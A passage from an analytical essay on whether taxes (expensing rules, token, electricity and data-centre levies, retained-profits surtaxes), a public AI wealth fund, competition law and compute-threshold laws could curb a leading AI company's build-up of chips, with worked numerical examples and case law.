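The last column spreads the deduction evenly over five years, which simplifies the real schedule. Without expensing, a company that spends its $10 billion on chips still owes $1.68 billion in tax. If it had no other money, it could buy only about $8.2 billion of chips. It would get the remaining deductions over the next four years, so expensing mainly delays the tax. But a company that buys more chips every year can keep delaying it.

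A higher tax rate would not make the chips a worse investment, because the government would cover the same share of their price as it takes of their proceeds. Suppose the company expects $10 billion of chips to bring in $15 billion. At a 21% rate, the deduction saves $2.1 billion, so the chips cost $7.9 billion after tax, and the company keeps $11.85 billion of what they earn. At a 50% rate, the chips cost $5 billion after tax and the company keeps $7.5 billion. In both cases the company gets back one and a half times what it spent, just as it would with no tax.

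This assumes the company has taxable profit to deduct the cost from. OpenAI, which expects to spend more than it earns for years, may have none. It could carry its tax losses forward, but they would bring in no cash now. A lab that rents chips deducts the rent as an ordinary cost, and its supplier gets the benefit of expensing. Data-centre buildings generally don't qualify for expensing, so the company in the table would owe some tax if it spent part of its $10 billion on buildings.

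In 2026, two Democratic senators proposed ending expensing for data centres, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Mark Warner led a bill, S. 5054, in July. In August, Ron Wyden released the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which would also remove two smaller tax breaks. The staff expected large cloud companies to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres that year and argued that the companies needed no encouragement to build. If so, ending expensing would raise money without changing many decisions to build, but it would still leave the companies with less cash in the years when they were growing fastest.

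Some proposals would instead tax only excess profits, those above a normal return on investment. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on a true windfall does not reduce the investment behind it. They add that such windfalls are hard to tax and that substantial revenue may be years away.

Suppose an excess profits tax treats a 10% return on capital as normal and takes half of any profit above that. A company with $100 billion of capital and $25 billion of profit would owe $7.5 billion. Buying another $20 billion of chips would raise the amount it could earn before the tax applied by $2 billion a year. The tax doesn't apply to buying or using chips, and a company can reduce it by overstating its capital or moving profits abroad. It slows reinvestment only if the company can't replace the $7.5 billion with outside money. The windfall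 clause, a voluntary version of this tax, has the same weakness.

### Taxes on chips, data centres and electricity

A compute tax could apply when a company buys chips, for each year it owns them, or when it uses them. A 10% purchase tax would add $1 billion to a $10 billion chip purchase, whether or not the company made a profit, although sellers might absorb some of it. The company could avoid the tax by renting chips in a country without one.

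Gordon and Patel discuss a tax on the computing power used to train models. A lab that learned to train the same model with half the computation would owe half as much, even if it owned as many chips as before. Serving customers would not be taxed, so the lab could use its spare chips for that and spend the revenue on more chips.

Wyden's proposal comes closer to a tax on owning hardware. It would charge data-centre operators a low single-digit percentage of their gross receipts (sales before deducting costs). A company that runs its own models in its own data centre has no sales of that computing power to tax, so the staff would estimate minimum receipts from the data centre's running costs plus a profit margin.

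The exact tax rate and margin have not been set, but suppose they are 3% and 20%. A data centre has chips and buildings that cost $2 billion a year over their lifetimes, and it spends another $1 billion a year on power, rent and wages. Its minimum receipts are these costs plus the 20% margin, or $3.6 billion, so the tax is at least $108 million. Each additional $1 billion of annual chip costs adds $36 million to the minimum tax, making expansion only 3.6% more expensive.

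The minimum tax would also reach labs that rent compute, because it would cover any data centre that sells more than half its services to a customer with at least $2 billion a year of such expenses. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was more than four times that amount in the first half of 2026 alone. The rules would also apply when a big company controls a data centre through loans or guarantees without owning it. Of the taxes that American lawmakers proposed in 2026, this one has the most thorough rules against avoidance. The staff nevertheless say that it will not end data-centre development, and the low rate makes that claim credible.

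An electricity tax is simpler, because utilities already measure electricity use. Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. At that rate, OpenAI would pay about $280 million a year if it continuously used all 3.2 gigawatts it has contracted for its site in Georgia. That is less than 1% of the $30 billion or more that the site could cost to build. Senator Elizabeth Warren also wants a tax based on energy use, under which "the bigger the data center, the more they pay", as quoted by Jacobs in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*.

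Taxes on electricity fall mostly on running chips, because idle chips use little power. A company can reduce its tax bill by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, which would make its computing cheaper but could lead it to buy more chips.

### Taxes on tokens

Token taxes apply later in the loop, when a company sells what its models produce. Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August, and the House referred it to two committees. AI companies would pay the higher of two amounts: 2% of the value of their tokens, or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies. These rates would apply when unemployment is 5% or less, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. They would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such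 as housing construction and child care.

At a 3% rate, Anthropic would owe about $2 billion a year if the tax applied to all of its revenue, which was $67 billion annualized in the third quarter. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft a much larger share, 20% of its revenue, and has kept expanding while doing so.

The tax looks practical because AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, as an article in The American Prospect argues. Taxing by value, rather than at a fixed amount per token, also prevents a company from lowering its tax by redesigning its system so that each token covers more text. A company could still try to reduce the taxable value by charging little for AI and more for other software sold with it. The revenue alternative and the rules on affiliated companies make some of these tactics harder.

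Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because there may be no sale to tax. Under the bill described in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company that runs such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs.

A tax on sales does not apply to the tokens that a lab produces for its own research unless the law assigns them a value. A lab could therefore owe less by shifting compute from serving customers to building better models. The lost revenue would limit how much compute it could shift, but a lab with plenty of investors' money could shift quite a lot.

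Gordon and Patel argue that any AI tax has two conflicting aims, raising money and slowing AI. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves less to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI much. Casar's bill needs revenue for its jobs programme, so its sponsors have a reason to keep the rate below the level that would seriously restrain a lab.

### The case for taxing hardware rather than software

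Hardware may become a better thing to tax as AI improves. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys the taxes and transfers that economists have proposed for a world in which AI can do every economically valuable task. Companies can copy software almost instantly but have to build chips and robots, so the paper argues that once software is abundant, hardware limits production and its owners collect most of the income.

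In their model, output *Y* depends on physical capital *K*, which includes chips and robots, and on thinking *S*, which people or AI can supply:

*Y* = (α*K*^θ + (1 − α)*S*^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below zero.

A negative θ means that neither input can easily replace the other. With α = 0.5, θ = −1 and one unit of each input, output is 1 and each input earns half of the income. If AI increases *S* to 9 while *K* stays at 1, output rises only to 1.8, and hardware's share of income rises to 90%.

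A token tax would draw on the share going to thinking, which has dropped to 10%. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect the tax to become ineffective in the long run. At first it could work well, even better than a tax on capital, because ownership of AI services is more concentrated than ownership of capital. They also note that AI companies may find it easier to manipulate the price of their services than the rental price of hardware.

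The result depends on software continuing to grow faster than hardware. But the paper also assumes that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, which in this formula would keep hardware's share constant and below 100%. A token tax would then still raise revenue. The formula is only an illustration, but the long-run case against token taxes seems weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

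In their survey, Growiec and colleagues favour either taxing capital and giving everyone an equal payment, or giving everyone a share of the capital. They treat permits to build compute as similar to a capital tax. These policies are all meant to reduce inequality. Growiec and colleagues do not estimate how much each would slow chip purchases, and they count discouraged investment as a drawback.

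Consumption taxes would do little to slow reinvestment in compute. The survey favors them for the transition because a constant tax on spending does not discourage people from accumulating capital. A company that put all its revenue into chips would have no consumption to tax. Growiec and colleagues see a danger in the extreme case where AI absorbs a large part of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax capital directly.

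### Taxing profits that a company keeps

Taxes on dividends can make reinvestment more attractive, and higher rates strengthen that incentive. If a company pays a dividend, its shareholders owe tax that year. If it buys chips instead, the shares may rise in value, but shareholders usually owe nothing until they sell. Gordon and Patel recommend taxing capital income more effectively, including by ending a rule that cancels the tax on gains when an owner dies. That would collect more tax from AI's owners, but it would tax their income rather than the purchase, ownership or use of hardware.

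The United States has tried taxing retained profits directly. In 1936 Congress added a surtax on whatever profit a company did not distribute:

| Part of the year's profit that the company kept | Surtax rate |
|---|---|
| First 10% | 7% |
| Next 10% | 12% |
| Next 20% | 17% |
| Next 20% | 22% |
| Remaining 40% | 27% |

Under the 1930s surtax on retained profits, a company with $10 billion of profit after ordinary income tax would have owed $2.05 billion if it kept everything, but only $190 million if it kept a fifth. Buying equipment did little to reduce the tax because companies then deducted its cost gradually. If Congress revived the surtax today and still let companies deduct equipment costs immediately, a company that spent the $10 billion on chips would have no taxable profit and owe nothing. A modern version would therefore have to tax accounting profit instead.

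A company could also pay a large dividend, avoid most of the surtax and then sell new shares to fund its expansion. In *Internal Finance and Investment* (1995), Charles Calomiris and Glenn Hubbard therefore reasoned that a manufacturer that kept its profits and paid a high surtax must have found outside money even more expensive. They sorted firms by the surtax rate each paid and compared how closely each group's investment followed its cash flow.

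The firms that paid the highest surtax rates tended to be smaller and growing, and their investment closely followed their cash flow. Firms that paid low rates showed no such link. The surtax therefore put the most pressure on companies that had few other ways to pay for growth.

A surtax on retained profits could widen the leader's advantage. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it went public, so it could probably pay dividends and replace much of the money by selling shares, while a smaller rival might not find buyers. But even a very large lab can run short of willing investors, as OpenAI's difficult funding round in autumn 2026 showed. Congress cut its earlier surtax sharply in 1938 and ended it the next year, after businesses had blamed it for discouraging investment.

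The accumulated earnings tax, which is still in force, is easier for a lab to avoid. It is a 20% tax on profits that a company retains so that its shareholders can avoid income tax. But it exempts money kept for the reasonable needs of the business, including reasonably foreseeable future needs. A lab with a definite plan to buy chips would have a strong claim to the exemption. The tax would give a lab with $10 billion sitting idle a reason to spend the money, possibly on chips.

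### Public stakes in AI companies

A government can also take shares instead of cash. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, including models, data centres, chips and advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half the company. Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026).

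The company would lose no cash, just as under a windfall clause paid in shares, so it could keep spending its profits on chips. The public would still share in the gains.

It might not stay invested for long. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, partly on direct payments to Americans. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders said the money would come from dividends. At Anthropic's December value of $1.4 trillion, half the company would be worth $700 billion, and 5% of that is $35 billion. Because the fund would own only half the shares, Anthropic would have to pay $70 billion in dividends, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue, for the fund to receive that much.

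So the fund would have to accept much smaller payments, or press the companies to pay dividends with money they could otherwise spend on compute. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) argues that the bill would probably also lower the companies' value, which would shrink the payments further.

The bill would also make outside capital more expensive. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund, raises $10 billion by selling new shares. The other existing owners' combined stake would normally fall from 50% to about 45.5%, but under the bill it would fall to about 40.9%, twice the usual drop.

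Another clause bars an AI company from being held by an entity in any other business. Read literally, it would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google to give up theirs in Anthropic. These rules could reduce compute spending more than the original transfer of shares.

The fund would also have votes and board seats, and its representatives could put public safety ahead of the company's financial interests, which might include opposing a chip order. With half the votes, the fund could block a proposal but not pass one alone. The bill forbids the fund from using its votes to coordinate competing companies, so it could hold back one lab but not arrange for several to slow down together.

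Milder versions have wider support. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, and Donald Trump has spoken favourably about a government stake. If such a fund bought ordinary shares and stayed out of management decisions, it would have little effect on chip orders. Buying new shares directly from a company would give it more money for compute.

### Would the investment go abroad?

Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, as saying that if you tax AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". Three Tax Foundation analysts object more specifically, Leddy reports, that companies might build data centres outside the United States because neither Warner's bill nor Wyden's proposal covers them there. The analysts would rather tax the profits from investment, with the same deductions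 for every kind. That would protect American competitiveness, but it would also preserve expensing, which is why a profits tax does so little to discourage chip purchases.

Wyden's staff acknowledge that foreign data centres need more thought, but suggest that practical barriers, such as America's lead in infrastructure, may keep companies from leaving. That is plausible for a tax of a few percent, since power supplies and construction delays often matter more to a project than a tax that small. It is much less plausible for a rate high enough to cut chip purchases substantially.

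Sanders's bill would still treat a company as American after it moved its headquarters abroad if its old shareholders kept more than half of the new foreign parent, unless the group had substantial business in its new country. Growiec and colleagues mention another approach, which bases a company's contribution to a public fund on its domestic sales. Moving data centres abroad would then not reduce what a lab owed on its sales to American customers.

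A move abroad is a bigger problem for limiting the leader's compute than for raising tax revenue. The government loses revenue, but the company keeps its chips and can serve American customers from another country. A tax based on the hardware's location would then fail completely unless other countries charged something similar.

Some investment would probably disappear rather than move. Gordon and Patel warn that taxing AI enough to sharply reduce its use would mean less growth and productivity. A narrower tax might limit that loss. Wyden's minimum-receipts rule, for example, would apply to operators with more than about $25 billion of data-centre assets and to very large customers, so many smaller companies would be exempt. A higher rate for the large companies alone would put more pressure on the leader without raising costs for everyone else, though some of the chips it gave up would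 go to its rivals.

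## Can competition law stop a company from buying up compute?

Competition authorities can block a takeover or challenge an exclusive contract, but they have little power over a company that simply orders more chips than anyone else. Much of their early work on AI concerned cloud companies' investments in AI labs. American officials studied three of these deals and British officials reviewed the same three, but neither blocked any.

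### What the FTC found in the cloud deals

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents the results. FTC staff read internal company documents but redacted or anonymised much of what they published, so readers often can't tell which company wrote what.

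The FTC put the total investment in the three partnerships at more than $20 billion. The publicly reported figures were:

| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Lab's promised spending on that company's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

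So a large part of the money went back to the investors to pay for computing, which the staff call "circular spending". Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. One cloud company had publicly claimed that its investment and its cloud contract were separate decisions. But in the internal documents, a cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment as its first reason for a partnership. Another wrote that it risked little by building hardware for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the partner ran out of money.

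The investors also gained varying degrees of influence over the labs. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Some contracts, including Microsoft's, had exclusivity terms. In at least one case, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

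In the documents, one cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this was driving "hoarding behavior". In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many chips for a short time but couldn't sign long contracts. The FTC staff say they don't know whether that company's capacity for start-ups has changed since. Both complaints come from a period of severe shortage, but they are the best evidence in the study that a few buyers' demand for compute can leave others without it.

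A study of this kind does not order companies to change their practices, and the companies did not have to change any contract terms. The FTC used a power that lets it demand information without a specific enforcement case in mind, and its staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report, according to the FTC. Lina Khan, then the chair, said the partnerships could lock labs in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. Two commissioners objected to the part of the report on possible effects on competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson called that part speculation and told readers to skip it or treat it with great scepticism. He warned that hasty regulation could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle", but he also wanted the FTC to prevent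 big technology companies from controlling AI developers to blunt a competitive threat.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection. She thought the report made clear how much Google, Amazon and Microsoft shape AI markets, and suggested later examining whether such contracts restrict free speech.

Ferguson became chair three days after signing his statement. By August 2025, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain because the new administration's emphasis on AI dominance seemed to be changing the agency's priorities.

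### Why Britain could not review the same deals

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could do more than study the partnerships only if they counted as mergers. To count, a deal must give the buyer some control over the other company, or more than it had before. The deal must also be big enough, measured by the target's UK sales or by the two companies' combined share of a UK market. The CMA must act within four months of the deal or of the day it is told the important facts, whichever is later.

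Control can mean much less than ownership. The lowest level is "material influence", which a company might have if it could veto some of another company's plans. The next level is de facto control, where it can decide those plans.

| Deal and date of decision | Control | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic, September 2024 | Undecided | Too small |
| Google–Anthropic, November 2024 | No material influence | UK sales too small, market share undecided |
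| Microsoft–OpenAI, March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Undecided |

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did not decide in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because the partnership did not meet the thresholds for review. Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold, and the CMA found no market in which the two companies together supplied 25%. Because the size test depends on sales, a lab that spends billions on compute can still be too small for review.

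That gap has narrowed because Anthropic has grown much faster than the threshold, which Parliament raised to £100 million from January 2025. If 1% of Anthropic's $67 billion in annualized revenue came from Britain, it would easily exceed the new threshold.

Google had no votes in Anthropic and no right to a board seat. It could consult Anthropic's managers about significant business issues, but the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA considered Google's roles as shareholder, lender, supplier and distributor together and concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

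Microsoft's case was closer. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA had not looked into the deal that year because OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain, and by the time of the inquiry it was years too late to review that step. The CMA could only ask whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, perhaps during the five days in November 2023 when Microsoft helped to bring Sam Altman back.

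The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft had a "high level" of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA gave particular weight to the fact that Microsoft had given up part of its exclusivity in January 2025, which made OpenAI less dependent on it for compute. The same change therefore helped take the deal outside merger law and let OpenAI buy from more suppliers. Microsoft had commercial reasons for the change, but an authority that worries about dependence on one supplier will tend to welcome a lab's freedom to buy more elsewhere.

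The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. Its scrutiny lasted about 14 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025). The formal inquiry began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) page. Critics suspected that government pressure to support economic growth had influenced the result, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The timing gives some reason for that suspicion, though the published reasoning doesn't depend on growth policy. The CMA also said that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

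### Competition cases since then

Several more cases have involved AI companies or their suppliers, but they concern different things, and at least one that people might take for a competition case is about protecting children:

| Who acted, and when | Subject | Type of case |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, from late 2024 | Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses, according to press reports | Competition |
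| Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, August 2025 | Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into its devices | Private competition lawsuit |
| FTC, September 2025 | How companion chatbots affect children and teenagers | Consumer protection study |
| European Commission, November 2025 | Whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds are "gatekeepers" | Digital competition rules |
| European Commission, December 2025 | Meta's limits on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp, and Google's use of publishers' content for AI | Competition |
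| FTC, December 2025 | Nvidia's $5 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel, which the agency allowed | Merger review |

The European cloud investigations are the most relevant to compute. European law places extra duties on gatekeepers, which are companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. One such duty is making it easier for customers to take their data elsewhere. None of these duties limits how many chips Amazon or Microsoft may own. A lab that could move its work between clouds more easily might even get more compute, because it could use spare capacity wherever it found it.

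Investments by chip suppliers raise a worry similar to the one in the FTC study. OpenAI will probably spend some of the $30 billion Nvidia committed to it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia could also favour OpenAI over other labs when chips are short. An authority could forbid this preference, which would change who got the chips without reducing the number Nvidia sold. There is no public sign that any authority has tried to block the investment.

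### Would blocking the deals spread compute more widely?

Khan was concerned that a cloud company might reserve chips for the lab it part-owns and leave other labs waiting. Cloud companies also learn a lot from their partner labs. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need, which is valuable to a company deciding where to build its next data centre.

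Amazon takes the opposite view, saying that its investment in Anthropic was "helping to spur entry and competition", as The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* reported. Anthropic's later history supports this claim, though Amazon had an obvious interest in making it. In 2023 Anthropic was a much smaller rival to OpenAI. By December 2026 its valuation was higher than the one OpenAI was seeking from investors, and Amazon and Google had supplied it with money and chips.

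American officials came to accept part of this argument in another case. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, as part of the remedy for Google's internet search monopoly. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise capital. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of future investments, saying a ban could have unintended consequences for AI.

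If an authority blocks a deal, the effect on the concentration of compute depends on who uses the chips instead. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 spare chips and plans to invest $2 billion in a lab, which will spend the money renting them. If the authority blocks the investment and the cloud company rents the chips to 20 start-ups, compute becomes less concentrated. If the cloud company uses the chips to train its own models, an already large company grows and the lab may fail. The total number of chips in use is the same either way.

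The documents in the FTC study make the second outcome plausible. All three cloud companies develop their own models. One called its partnership a bridge until its own model could compete, and executives at another agreed that it made little sense to pay for both a partner's models and a rival effort of their own. Without a partner, such a company would probably put more of its compute into its own models.

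Banning particular contract terms looks more promising than blocking investment. A ban on exclusive supply, or on requiring a lab to launch first on its investor's cloud, would leave the money available and make it easier for other companies to compete. For a new lab with little revenue, a cloud investor may be the only realistic source of enough chips. OpenAI and Anthropic can now raise enormous sums elsewhere, so the argument that a deal helps a small challenger is much weaker in their case.

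### Growth by ordering chips

Merger law hardly applies to a company that expands by ordering new hardware. American law requires companies to notify the authorities before large acquisitions, but it exempts goods sold in the ordinary course of business. A lab might have to notify the authorities and wait before buying a smaller lab for $1 billion, but it could order $100 billion of new chips from a manufacturer without doing either.

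In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court set out what the government has to prove under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US law on monopolies. The company must have monopoly power, the power to control prices or exclude competitors in some market. It must also have gained or kept that power wilfully, rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

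Grinnell had 87% of the national market for a type of insurer-approved alarm service, and had bought several competitors. A lab that grew by selling a better model and spending the proceeds on chips would have a strong defence, because this is close to growth from a superior product, which the Court did not count as monopolization.

An older case is more useful to anyone who wants to challenge a build-up of compute. In 1945 a federal appeals court held that Alcoa, the only American producer of new aluminium, had illegally monopolised the market. Alcoa argued that it had merely kept up with demand. Judge Learned Hand replied that nothing had forced it "to keep doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". He counted it against Alcoa that it had met each newcomer with new capacity already built into a large organisation, even though it had not bought up its rivals to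 gain that capacity.

With compute in place of aluminium, the description closely fits a leading AI company. But Alcoa had about 90% of its market. Hand thought that 60% or 64% might not be enough to make a company a monopolist, and that 33% certainly was not. A company with a third of the world's AI compute would therefore not count as a monopolist even under this unusually strict decision.

The FTC took a very different view of expansion in a 1980 case about du Pont, a chemical company that made titanium dioxide, a white pigment for paint and paper. Du Pont had a cheaper process than its rivals and planned to capture most of the growth in demand. It built a large new plant and refused to license its process. The agency's own lawyers accused it of attempting to monopolise the market by setting prices high enough to finance its expansion but too low for competitors to justify expanding. Du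 Pont's market share rose from about 30% in the early 1970s to more than 40% later in the decade.

The Commission found that Du Pont's plan to reinvest its pigment profits in more capacity was lawful. Du Pont had a real cost advantage and reason to expect the demand, and the evidence did not show that it was selling below cost. The Commission did not want to punish an efficient company for expanding to meet the demand it expected.

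A leading lab could say much the same about its chips. If it expects its customers to need twice as much computing next year, it can justify doubling its stock, and being wrong about that doesn't by itself break the law. The case against it would be stronger if its documents showed that it expected to leave chips idle and was ordering them to deter competitors.

Modern American courts are generally closer to *du Pont* than to *Alcoa* on this point. *du Pont*, an FTC decision, does not bind them, but it fits *Grinnell*'s distinction between growing through a better product and excluding rivals. European law also allows a company to become dominant by its own efforts, but forbids it from abusing that position. A large order for hardware is not abuse by itself.

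### When a rich buyer bids up the price

A rival might complain about the price of chips rather than the leader's size. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused Weyerhaeuser, a much bigger timber company, of overpaying for alder logs to drive the sawmill out of business. Weyerhaeuser bought about 65% of the region's alder logs. A jury awarded damages of about $79 million after automatic tripling, but the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict because the jury had applied too easy a test.

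The Court required a rival to prove two things:

1. The high bids raised the buyer's costs so far that it sold its own products at a loss.
2. The buyer had a dangerous probability of recovering that loss later, by using its power as a dominant buyer to push the price of the input down.

In this example, a chip usually costs $30,000, and running it over its lifetime costs another $15,000. The leader earns $80,000 from each chip. Its rival, which has a weaker model, earns $55,000 per chip.

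| Price of a chip | Leader's profit per chip | Rival's profit per chip |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| $45,000 | $20,000 | −$5,000 |
| $70,000 | −$5,000 | −$30,000 |

If the leader bids the price up to $45,000, the rival can no longer afford to buy. The leader still makes $20,000 on each chip, so the rival's claim fails the first part of the test. Nearly all the harm people fear from a well-funded AI leader could legally happen under the conditions in this row of the table.

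If the leader buys a million chips at $70,000 each, it loses $5 billion, and the rival can then try to prove the second part. To recover that money, the leader would have to force the price below the usual $30,000 once its competitors had gone. At $25,000 it would save $5,000 a chip, so it would need to buy another million chips to break even, ignoring interest. Alder logs came from many landowners, but a few companies design most AI chips, and Nvidia has a lot of bargaining power. It would have little reason to accept $25,000, especially if it could sell to other industries or countries.

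The first part is not easy to prove either, even against an AI lab that loses money. OpenAI spends more than it earns, but its revenue in 2025 exceeded the direct costs of its service. A rival would want the court to count training costs too, and OpenAI would say that the chips used for training were an investment in later products. The outcome could depend on how the judge divided those costs between current and later products.

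Buying more chips than a company needs would not by itself prove the claim. The Court listed several innocent reasons for bidding high, including a mistaken forecast and hedging against future shortages, and a lab could easily give both to explain unused chips in a warehouse.

An exclusive contract would be easier to challenge. If a dominant lab paid a chipmaker to refuse its competitors' orders, a court could examine how much of the supply the contract closed off, and a competitor that sued would not have to show that the lab was selling at a loss.

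### How long a monopoly case takes

The American case over Google's search engine was about exclusive contracts. Google paid Apple and other companies to make its search engine the default on their devices and browsers. The government won, but it needed nearly five years to get from its complaint to a decision on remedies:

| Date | Event | Time since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | The Justice Department and a group of states sue | – |
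| September 2023 | Trial begins | 2 years 11 months |
| August 2024 | The judge rules that Google broke the law | 3 years 9 months |
| April 2025 | A second trial begins, on remedies | 4 years 6 months |
| September 2025 | The judge decides the remedies | 4 years 10 months |
| January 2026 | Google appeals | 5 years 3 months |

A company that doubled its compute every year would have about 29 times as much after four years and ten months. A court can order a company to stop certain conduct during a case, but the plaintiff has to show early on that it is likely to win, which is hard when the conduct is buying chips.

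The judge, Amit Mehta, refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts for search and for its Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Google could still pay for default placement as long as the deal was not exclusive. Mehta took into account that AI chatbots had given Google new competition since 2020. An order about compute would also have to deal with a market that had changed during the case, because the chips in dispute at the start would be old by the end.

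The *Alcoa* case took even longer. The government sued in 1937 and won on appeal in 1945, but it did not get its main order on ownership until 1950, when a judge required the shareholders who controlled both Alcoa and its Canadian sister company to sell their stake in one of them. By then Alcoa had two serious American competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser, because after the war the government had sold or leased them aluminium plants built with public money.

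## Do today's compute laws cap what a company may own?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that impose extra duties on companies whose AI models exceed a compute threshold, but none of these laws limits how many chips a company may own. The thresholds are measured in operations used to train a single model. A company that crosses one has to assess risks, publish documents and report safety incidents. A few other rules have restricted where companies could send chips or build data centres. Those rules can delay or move a project, but a rich company has several ways around them.

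### What the thresholds trigger

Lawmakers measure training compute in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes training compute as a stand-in for danger. Regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, while they can estimate the compute in advance.

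The American figure of 10^26 FLOP (1 followed by 26 zeros) comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to tell the federal government about training runs above that size and share the results of their safety tests. A company also had to report any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second, which is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but the order did not limit how many such clusters it could own. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

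Three states have since used the 10^26 figure in their own laws, while the EU chose a threshold ten times lower:

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
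| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | As in California, but with 72 hours to report, plus a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

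In the three states, the heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The EU has no such size test.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. The provider can contest this presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold as technology improves. The duties listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* concern documents, risks and incidents, and do not include a limit on chips.

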